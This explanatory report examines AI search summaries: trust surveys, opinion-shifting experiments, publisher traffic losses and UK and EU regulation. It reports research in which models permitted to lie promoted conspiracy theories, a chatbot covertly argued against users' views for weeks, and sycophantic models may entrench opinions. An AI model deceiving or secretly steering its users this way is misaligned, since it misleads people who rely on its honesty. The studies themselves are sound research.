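A false answer misleads only the readers who believe it, and the earlier calculations about a million readers assumed that every reader did. People say in surveys that they are fairly wary of AI answers, but in experiments the answers still change participants' opinions, at least for the few minutes that most experiments last.

### What people say about trust

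Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults surveyed in August 2026 said they saw the summaries at least sometimes. 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran both surveys. Eddy notes that summaries may have become more common, people may notice them more, or both. In their audit, Xu and colleagues worried that many users might not realise a machine had written the text. The survey results make this less of a concern, though 9% of respondents weren't sure how often they saw summaries, and people who recognise some may still miss others.

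In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they ever read AI search summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. Among adults under 30, 72% read them. Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that in August 2025, 53% of Americans who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Republicans and Democrats trusted them equally, which is unusual for an American source of information and encouraging for anyone who hopes, as Matthews does, that AI will give the public a shared picture of the world.

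In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey covering dozens of countries, about a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In Britain the figure for chatbots was just 6%, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. Yet a BBC survey published in October 2025 found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The two surveys probably asked about different things, since trust is unlikely to have fallen that far in less than a year. A survey's trust figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question.

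People use AI even when they are wary of it. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. Continuing to use chatbots may be reasonable if the errors are minor or easy to spot, but people can report only the errors they notice.

In *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, Wang and Reed (2026) found that seven in ten American adults at least sometimes use search engines for news. Many of them do so to verify a story or to find further details. Someone who doubts a claim from Google's chatbot and looks it up on Google may now get an answer from a closely related model.

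In the six-country survey by Simon and colleagues, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. This share is probably too high, since records of real browsing show far fewer clicks.

### Links, labels and blame

Links seem to reassure people even when they don't open them. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references to AI search answers raised people's trust, including when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and people who worked outside the technology industry.

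The extra trust that citations bring can be misplaced, since Agnoli and colleagues found that health Overviews with citations were no more accurate than those without. But a higher trust rating doesn't prove that anyone believed a particular false claim, and most links in real AI answers are not invented.

Two other randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues summarise come closer to measuring what people do with a wrong answer. Participants completed a task using either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those with the AI tool took half as long and made fewer searches. They did about as well as the people with ordinary search when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

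Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that people reach the right conclusion 80% of the time with ordinary search. With the AI tool, they do so 80% of the time when its answer is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong 9% of the time, people who use it reach the right conclusion 76.4% of the time overall. They lose less than four percentage points of accuracy and save half their time. Many people would accept that when choosing a car but not when choosing a dose of medicine.

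Aral and colleagues recommend highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, which reduced over-reliance in these experiments without slowing people down. They also recommend putting a badge on claims that reputable sources dispute. Google's standard warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't show which parts of an answer are doubtful or disputed.

Labeling a text as AI-generated doesn't make readers more resistant to it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, some labeled as written by AI and others by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages moved their views by almost 10 points regardless of the label. AI labels are already fairly common. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that across nine countries an average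 of 24% of people had seen one in the previous week.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do works better than a simpler label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both on 60 British policy issues. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while the simpler label did little. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different issues towards one another, so the agreement across all 60 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. An operator that secretly slants its answers is also unlikely to attach such a disclosure.

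Readers may also blame news providers for an AI system's mistakes. In the BBC's survey, people held news providers as well as AI developers responsible, even for errors that the AI had introduced. When Gemini presented a satirical sketch from Radio France as reporting, some readers would probably have thought less of Radio France. An AI system's mistakes could therefore weaken trust in the organisations that might correct them.

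### An experiment with raw milk and fluoride

Answers can change opinions even among people who say they distrust them. The most direct evidence comes from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, by a team from the universities of Maryland and Washington. In April 2025 the team showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about one of four disputed health topics (raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food). Each page listed twelve results in random order, with made-up web addresses. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

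About a fifth of the participants saw only this list. The others also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The team had told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to summarise the results but stress only the benefits or only the harms. The benefits version for raw milk, for example, mentioned digestion, allergies and the immune system.

The summaries contained only information that was already in the headlines and snippets below them, and participants in all groups spent about the same time on the page. Only the selection, emphasis and repetition of one side's points could therefore have made a difference, so the experiment tests the effect of editorial control.

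Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. Summaries that stressed benefits raised the average rating by 0.38 of a point, and summaries that stressed harms lowered it by 0.40. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 8 points on a 0–100 scale. The average person who saw a summary was closer to its position than about 60% of the people who saw none.

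An operator can choose either version, so the difference between their effects also matters. Two groups that saw the same results under opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The man who asks about wine is in a similar position, because both Overviews he might see draw on the same four pages.

The team also asked whether participants intended to use the product and whether they supported a policy on it, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table gives the shifts towards the summary's position, in standard deviations.

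| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.09, could be chance | 0.21 |
| Policy view | 0.04, could be chance | 0.23 |

The team's direct comparison of the two kinds of summary was inconclusive, so the table is weaker evidence than it appears that warnings affect policy views and praise doesn't. Even if both worked equally well, a gap as large as the one for policy would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

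A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but the summary's position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views. Text further down the page may therefore still influence people who scroll past the first few lines.

Summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes most among people who knew little about the topic. The effect shrank by about 0.19 of a point for each step up the six-point scale of familiarity, so someone two steps above the average would hardly have changed their attitude. The effect was also larger among people who trusted AI more. Neither familiarity nor trust detectably altered the effect of summaries that stressed harms, so readers who distrust AI may still be swayed by an alarming answer. The team measured familiarity after people had seen the page, and reading a summary could have made them feel more familiar with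 the topic.

### What the experiment leaves open

Participants gave their opinions immediately, so the effect could have worn off within hours. Studies that followed people for longer have mostly tested conversations with AI rather than search summaries. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that these conversations lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not raise anyone's. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the effect of a search summary faded at the same rate, a shift of 8 points would shrink to about 3 in a month, but the effect of a short text might well fade faster.

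The participants also hadn't chosen to search. They looked at a page they couldn't click on, for a study that paid a dollar and took less than five minutes. A parent with an injured child would read more carefully and might open a hospital's page. But someone who urgently needs an answer may be more willing to accept one. The team says it has since run a study with clickable results.

The summaries were also more one-sided than most Overviews are likely to be, and the neutral-looking page may have led participants to repeat what they had read instead of giving their own opinions. Both would make the effect larger in the experiment than in ordinary use.

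The most important limit on the comparison with older search engines is that everyone in the experiment got a balanced set of results in random order. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a search engine that put four favourable pages first would have shifted people's views just as much.

### What a slanted ranking could already do

*The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) tested slanted search results in five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but their order favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

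In the largest American experiment, 37% more people preferred the favoured candidate after seeing the slanted order than before. If 50 people out of 100 had preferred that candidate beforehand, 68 or 69 would have done so afterwards. When the researchers put one page for the rival near the top, hardly anyone noticed the slant.

These effects are very large, but the candidates were from an Australian election and the Americans knew almost nothing about them. The researchers repeated the experiment during India's 2014 election, with undecided voters who were about to choose between the candidates. The number of supporters rose by only about 10%, for example from 50 to 55.

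*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), a later study by the same researchers and two colleagues, found the effect again among 3,600 people in 39 countries. The slanted list produced a rise of 39%, which fell to 22% with a warning about the slant and to 14% with a more detailed warning. Only alternating the pages for the two candidates removed the effect.

An independent team, Draws and colleagues (2021), got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed people with mild views on five debated topics a balanced set of search results, ranked with different amounts of slant. The ranking made no detectable difference to their views. In further analysis, the team found signs that people adopted whichever view was most common among the pages they had examined. If so, ranking affects views by changing what people read, and has little effect on anyone who reads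 pages from both sides.

A slanted written answer may be harder to counter than a slanted ranking. In the experiment on health topics, a one-sided summary shifted people's views even though the search results were balanced, whereas a one-sided ordering of results didn't in the study by Draws and colleagues. The two studies used different topics, participants and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive. The difference would make sense, because people can scroll down a slanted ranking to find the other side's pages, while a slanted summary has already given them an overall conclusion.

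Epstein and Robertson's work is also a reason to be somewhat less alarmed about AI. For years, a search engine could apparently have shifted the preferences of undecided voters considerably, yet nobody has shown that Google used that power to win an election for anyone.

### Whether readers believe true answers more readily than false ones

AI answers can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it by answering those reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true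 and one misleading.

This result was surprising because many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs meet emotional needs and hardly respond to evidence. But the researchers had told the model to argue for the truth.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, it could raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who talked to the model promoting the theory rated it as more informative and came away with more trust in AI.

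Several other results favour the truth. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the damage from the false arguments. Arguments against the theories also clearly changed the social media posts that participants wrote for the experiment, while arguments in favour had little effect on the posts. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

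These safeguards work against deliberate deception. An instruction to be accurate would do little when a model has misread a web page, because the model doesn't treat its statement as false. The finding that corrections work is useful for unintended mistakes, such as telling a parent to keep a child awake, but somebody still has to notice the mistake and reach the people who read it.

Written answers can also teach people about subjects on which they held no false belief. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbots and search engines raised political knowledge by about the same amount. Melumad and Yun (2025) reported seven experiments with more than 10,000 people in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. People who had learned about a topic from an AI summary wrote shorter and less original advice about it than those who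 had read web pages, a drawback that a quiz about facts might not detect. The summary readers also felt they had learned less deeply, even when the summary came with links.

The two findings are compatible. A person may remember as many facts from a summary as from several web pages but understand less about how those facts fit together. That doesn't matter for checking a date, but it makes it harder for a voter to judge a tax policy. This supports the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that readers lose something even when the answer is right.

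### One point or twenty-one

Outside search, AI systems have become very good at changing people's opinions when instructed to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in almost 19,000 text conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even after the humans had prepared their topics and practised for hours. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

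Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why nobody has seen AI's ability to persuade at work outside experiments, when every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that this ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Subtle influence would be difficult to see, so the lack of visible cases is weak evidence against it, but a field experiment now supports their doubts.

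In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

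Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the covert effect could be due to chance. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for.

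The covert chatbot probably had few chances to argue, because most people use a chatbot for work, recipes and homework, and may go for weeks without mentioning economic policy. The open conversation was entirely about that subject. It also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

A search answer doesn't closely resemble either treatment.

| | Open conversation | Covert chatbot | One-sided search summary |
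|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the topic | The researchers | The user, if anyone | The user, in real life |
| Amount of argument | A whole conversation | Whatever fits into other conversations | About 100 words |
| Does the reader know the aim? | Yes | No | No |
| Shift, in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 | About 0.26 |

The first row shows an advantage that a search engine's operator has over the covert chatbot. People who search for a topic have raised it themselves, so every answer about it is relevant to them and the operator doesn't need to steer the conversation. This is the main reason to doubt that the 1-point result applies to search.

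The second row suggests the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage over human experts to the large amount of information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the experts did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An Overview loses most of that advantage because it has room for only a few hundred words. AI Mode could restore it because people can keep asking questions.

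People also have little chance to argue with an Overview. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed. A summary on a results page may seem even more fixed, although nobody has tested that.

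Conversation with a model can also move people's views further apart. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people who searched with a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used an ordinary results page. An opinionated model also strengthened the opinions they already had. Matthews fears that sycophantic models will cause this kind of divergence.

The effect on the whole public also depends on how many people look something up. Suppose that 5% of a country's adults search for water fluoridation in a year, that all of them read a one-sided summary, and that each moves by 8 points on a 100-point scale. The national average would then move by 0.4 of a point. Even in an election year, only 8% of American adults consult chatbots on politics, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).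 That figure leaves out people who searched for a candidate and read the Overview.

National averages can hide the local votes where AI answers matter most. If a town held a vote on fluoridation, far more of its residents than usual would look it up, and those who did would probably be more likely to vote. The same is true of candidates for judge or school board whom most people haven't heard of until they see the ballot. Experiments with both rankings and summaries found larger effects on people who knew little about the subject, and Google writes an Overview for nearly every search about what a politician is known for. An operator that slanted its answers would therefore be unlikely to change how people vote for president, but would have a much better chance of influencing small contests that hardly anyone else writes about.

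## What happens to the sites that supply the answers

Small elections are hard to look up partly because few reporters cover them, and AI answers could leave even fewer. Some critics think this is the worst danger. They argue that even if Google made every AI Overview accurate and fair, the public could still end up knowing less, because an answer can only contain what somebody has found out.

### How accurate answers could leave less to know

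Imagine a local news site that has 25 reporters, gets half its visits from Google and earns its money from advertising. One reporter spends three weeks establishing that four of the town's wells contain too much nitrate. When residents search for news about the water, they can read which wells to avoid in Google's AI Overview, and many of them never open the article.

Suppose the site loses 16% of its visits from Google in this way. That is 8% of all its visits and about 8% of its income. The lost income is roughly the pay of two reporters, so the editor lets two go. The next time a well is contaminated, nobody has three weeks to spend on the story. A resident who asks about the water gets an answer drawn from the water company's own page, which doesn't mention the problem. The site also has less worth reading, so it loses more visitors and income, which leads to more cuts.

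No audit that checks whether answers are accurate or whether sources support the claims would detect the damage, because the answer matches its source and the article that would have contradicted it doesn't exist. The missing article also leaves a data void, which anyone with a motive can fill. Researchers can measure more steps of this feedback loop than of Wihbey's, because it works mainly through money rather than through what people come to care about.

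### A field experiment with 1,065 people

The first step is the best documented. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised trial on people's own computers. The participants were Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that could alter web pages as they loaded. For two weeks in January and February 2026, 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

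More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an Overview in the group that never saw one, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. About 41% of the 68,089 searches in these two groups produced an Overview or would have. The table gives the results for that 41% from the June 2026 revision of the paper, as PPC Land reports them.

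| Outcome | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches in which the user opened no outside site | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks on ordinary links by 39.8% when they appeared (the estimate in the April draft was 38%). They also raised the share of zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced an Overview anyway, which is good evidence that the extension changed nothing else.

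Overviews appeared on only 41% of searches, so the loss across all searches is smaller. An Overview reduced clicks by 0.25, which averages out to about 0.10 clicks per search. People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 clicks per search and would have made about 0.63 without Overviews. The loss is about 16% of all clicks from Google to outside sites, the figure used for the imaginary news site. The loss would rise if Google showed Overviews on more searches.

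Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. Google chose where each Overview appeared, so differences between the questions may explain part of this. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. In the audits by Xu and colleagues and by Agnoli and colleagues, the top few links were more credible than the sites the Overviews cited, so the losses may fall heavily on credible sources.

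Overviews didn't measurably change how often people clicked on advertisements, though the trial was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. People also searched about as often with Overviews as without them. Google thus kept about as many paid clicks, while other sites lost unpaid ones.

People who saw Overviews were no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5, and their ratings of the quality of information and the ease of finding it were just as close. This is some evidence against the claim that readers gain what publishers lose. But a single rating after two weeks might not register half a minute saved on each of forty searches, and it can't show who found the right answer.

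The people sent to AI Mode clicked even fewer outside links, at 0.36 per search. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which makes this figure higher than if they had counted each question separately. Overall satisfaction was also much lower in this group, by more than a point. Many dropped out or found a way around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the study as exploratory. Being forced to use AI Mode for everything, including finding a website's front page, is also very different from choosing it for a long question.

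The trial covered only desktop computers in one country. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to the trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), but the final sample was smaller. This matters for the uncertain results, such as the one on advertising, but the fall in clicks is far too large to be due to chance.

### Other measurements of traffic

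Studies without random assignment also find that people click less when an AI summary appears. Tech-Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half* describes a Pew Research Center study that followed the browsing of about 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to search pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link inside it on just 1% of visits. Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its set of queries unrepresentative. The objection has some merit, because questions that produce a summary differ from other searches and might have led to fewer clicks anyway. The field experiment avoids that problem and still finds a fall of similar size.

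Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing, estimated in April 2025 that an Overview reduced clicks on the top-ranked page by 34.5%. PPC Land reports that the company's estimate had risen to 58% by February 2026. The increase may mean people had learned to rely on Overviews, but Google also changed the feature in the meantime, and Ahrefs's comparison can't separate the two effects.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with articles on the same subjects in languages whose readers didn't yet get Overviews. News about a volcano should raise visits to its article in every language, so a fall in English alone points to a cause that affected only English readers. Across more than 160,000 pairs of articles, Overviews reduced visits to the English ones by about 15%. Articles on culture lost more than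 those on science and technology. The comparison would be misleading if something else, such as greater use of ChatGPT in English-speaking countries, drew readers away at the same time.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed AI answers and young people's preference for video. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that news publishers had lost traffic since Google's AI Overviews arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

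### Whether the remaining clicks are worth more

Google's main reply is that the remaining clicks are better. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has called them "higher-quality clicks" from people who stay longer and are more likely to buy something. Her colleague Nick Fox said in May 2025 that, from Google's point of view, "the web is thriving".

The field experiment could test part of this. Hiding Overviews didn't make the average visit worse, as it should have if they mostly prevented visits in which somebody glanced at a page and left, because those visits would have come back. People in both groups were about equally likely to return to the results with the back button or to leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages they opened.

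None of these measures shows whether a visitor subscribed or bought anything, so the claim that the remaining clicks are higher quality could still be true in that sense. But a site that loses 39.8% of its clicks needs each remaining click to be worth about 66% more to make up for the loss. Google has the data to show whether that happens but hasn't published them.

British publishers should soon be able to check how Google's AI features affect their traffic. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists the figures Google must give them, including how often their pages appear in AI features, how many people click through and how valuable that traffic is. But Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher might not be able to tell which of the two reduces its traffic more.

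### Whether anyone is writing less

Losing visits hurts some sites much more than others. Xu and colleagues found advertising on 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited, and those pages earn money directly from visits. Many of the others presumably belong to health services, universities and charities, which have other income and will keep publishing advice about concussion however few people click. The loop therefore threatens local news more than it threatens medical guidelines.

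Some publishers say their income has already fallen. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, claimed in a lawsuit against Google that its commissions from shopping links had dropped by more than a third from their peak by the end of 2024. Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, partly to withstand sharp drops in traffic. Reach, which publishes the *Daily Mirror*, put 600 jobs at risk that September. These cases are weak evidence about the effect of Overviews, because newspapers were cutting jobs long before 2024 and a company suing Google has a reason to blame it.

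Broader data don't yet show a fall in reporting. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found a moderate decline in visits to news sites after August 2024, but no sign that AI was replacing editorial jobs. The share of publishers' job advertisements for editorial and content work had risen. However, that share could rise even while total hiring fell, and it is weak evidence of how many reporters attend council meetings. Publishers may also take a year or two to cut their newsrooms after their income falls.

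The clearest decline in contributions is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its visitors write the content, so losing visitors means less new content even if the site loses no revenue. When someone asks a chatbot instead of posting a question, nobody posts a public answer for the next person to find. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with forums on mathematics, which ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. The average quality of posts didn't change, so the site was losing good questions as well as bad ones.

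By the end of 2025, Stack Overflow was getting only a few thousand new questions a month, compared with about 200,000 at its peak in 2014. Chatbots aren't the only cause, since the decline began years before they appeared and many users disliked the site's strict moderation. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no similar fall in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people also go there to socialize.

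AI models became far better at programming even as contributions to Stack Overflow fell, which is a problem for the theory. The models could learn from manuals and existing code, and developers could train them by running the models' programs to see which ones worked. The last step of the loop, from fewer contributions to worse answers, failed in the field where the earlier steps are clearest. That step may still hold for subjects where a model can't test its answers, such as the safety of a town's wells.

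Evidence on whether ChatGPT has reduced contributions to Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in the number of edits or editors after ChatGPT's release. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) looked at individual articles and found that editing declined more on new, popular articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write. Both studies concern a chatbot that people had to seek out, whereas AI overviews in search results reach far more of the people who might have fixed a mistake while reading an article. The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

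### Theories of knowledge collapse

Because the later steps are hard to observe, some researchers have tried to work out in theory when the loop would keep reinforcing itself. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, comes closest to claiming that accurate answers can do harm. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and facts about one's own situation. A farmer with a sick crop, for instance, needs to know about plant diseases and about her own field. When she investigates her field, she also learns a little about the disease, and some of that knowledge reaches other farmers.

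An AI system that tells a farmer what to do saves her the investigation. Her decision may be better this year, but other farmers learn nothing from it. As general knowledge shrinks, investigating becomes less rewarding, so people do still less of it. If people readily cut back their efforts and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, after which it can make them worse off.

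The result depends on the assumption that only human effort adds to general knowledge, so it would no longer follow if an AI system made and published its own discoveries. The model also applies more to personalised advice than to search summaries, and it describes what could happen without estimating how close we are to the threshold.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulated people who could learn either from the full range of human knowledge or, at a discount, from an AI that mostly repeated common views. With a 20% discount, the public's beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The harm was smaller when people recognised that unusual knowledge was valuable and went looking for it.

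A related worry is that later models will learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that this can make rare material disappear. A small statistical example shows why. A program sees 100 numbers, estimates their average and variance, and generates 100 new numbers for the next program to learn from. If it uses the simplest estimate of variance, the result is on average 1% too low, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After *t* rounds,

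expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/100)^*t*

After 100 rounds, only about 37% of the variance is left. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this happens when each round replaces the old data. When developers keep the original human text and add to it, the errors stay limited. But old text can't supply this week's news, so their solution works better for questions about history than for questions about current events.

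A gradual loss would also be easy to miss. If a fifth of the useful pages on a subject went out of date each year and sites began publishing 8% fewer new ones, the number of useful pages would be 1.6% lower after one year, 5.4% lower after five and 8% lower in the long run. Better models could make answers more accurate for years despite such a loss, so the recent improvement in accuracy doesn't refute the theory.

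In the same example, the loss stops at 8% unless thinner pages drive away still more readers, so a decline need not become a collapse. If answers became noticeably worse, many people would presumably go back to opening links, and the sites would recover some income. But this depends on readers noticing the problem. They can notice that an answer about a film is wrong, but they can hardly notice that an investigation never took place.

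### Letting publishers opt out

Until this year, a site could keep its text out of Overviews only by also giving up the snippets under its ordinary links, or by leaving Google's index. On 3 June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to give British publishers a separate way to withhold single pages or whole sections from its AI search features, and to keep their text out of the training of its models. Google may not lower the ordinary ranking of publishers who opt out. It must also name and link its sources clearly, and it has nine months to fully comply.

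Google announced its own opt-out the same day, tested it first in Britain and finished rolling it out on 31 August, according to Hello Partner. Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* reports that Google has promised not to use a site's choice as a ranking signal in ordinary search results.

Opting out of Google's AI Overviews gives a single publisher little protection. Suppose ten newspapers cover a storm and one opts out. Google can write the Overview from the other nine, so that paper still loses the readers who stop at the Overview, and also loses anyone who would have clicked its citation. If all ten opted out, Google would have much less to summarise and readers would return to the links. Each paper has a reason to stay in even though all ten might gain by leaving together, and competition law may forbid them from agreeing to do so.

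However, being cited brings a publisher little traffic. Links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in the field experiment. Agarwal and Sen conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic from a search with an Overview whether it opts in or out. They suggest that regulators consider changes to the page's design instead, such as much more prominent source links. Their results imply that moving Overviews down the page might restore more clicks, but nobody has tested this in a randomized experiment.

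Opting out could also make answers worse. If the most careful publishers leave, Google will base its answers on those that remain, and readers won't know which sources are missing. A site with an exclusive story has more bargaining power until another site rewrites the story.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) is meant to improve publishers' bargaining position, which the CMA expects will lead to better web content, but it doesn't require Google to pay them. The CMA has said it may propose more measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) predicted in March that the draft rules would fail because they left Google's market power untouched. That seems right about payment, because Google handles more than 90% of British searches and a publisher that refuses its terms has no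 search engine of similar size to turn to.

### Making Google pay

Several AI companies have signed licensing deals with publishers. The European Publishers Council says in a complaint described by PYMNTS that Google has "largely avoided doing so" because its control of search gives it the content anyway.

Licence fees would replace some of the lost advertising money. Agarwal and Sen point out that the fees wouldn't replace the lost visitors, some of whom would have become subscribers. Large publishers could also negotiate better terms than small ones, so licensing would do little for a local site with 25 reporters. Publishers that depended on Google's payments might also hesitate to investigate Google.

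Google has some reason to keep its sources going. It answers most of the questions, so it would suffer most of the damage if the pages behind the answers disappeared. A small operator has less reason to pay for reporting, because it would bear the whole cost while its competitors could summarise the same facts. But it is doubtful that Google's motive is strong enough, since the damage would arrive slowly and the savings from not paying are immediate.

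The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for staying out of its AI summaries, according to Sinico's *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (2025). In the summer of 2026, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision. Their answers could decide the outcome, according to *Publishers asked to weigh in on Google AI content opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report carried by FBC News.

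French publishers are also challenging Google, which introduced Overviews and AI Mode in France only on 22 July 2026. Within weeks, a press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for them, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 October, five organisations that represent magazines, trade papers, online news sites and other web businesses announced a complaint to the European Commission, which can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. They object that Google uses publishers' articles for answers that replace visits to the publishers' sites, and that publishers have no effective control over this. Their statement contains no traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Such figures would be unusually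 informative, because the late launch allows a comparison of French sites before and after July.

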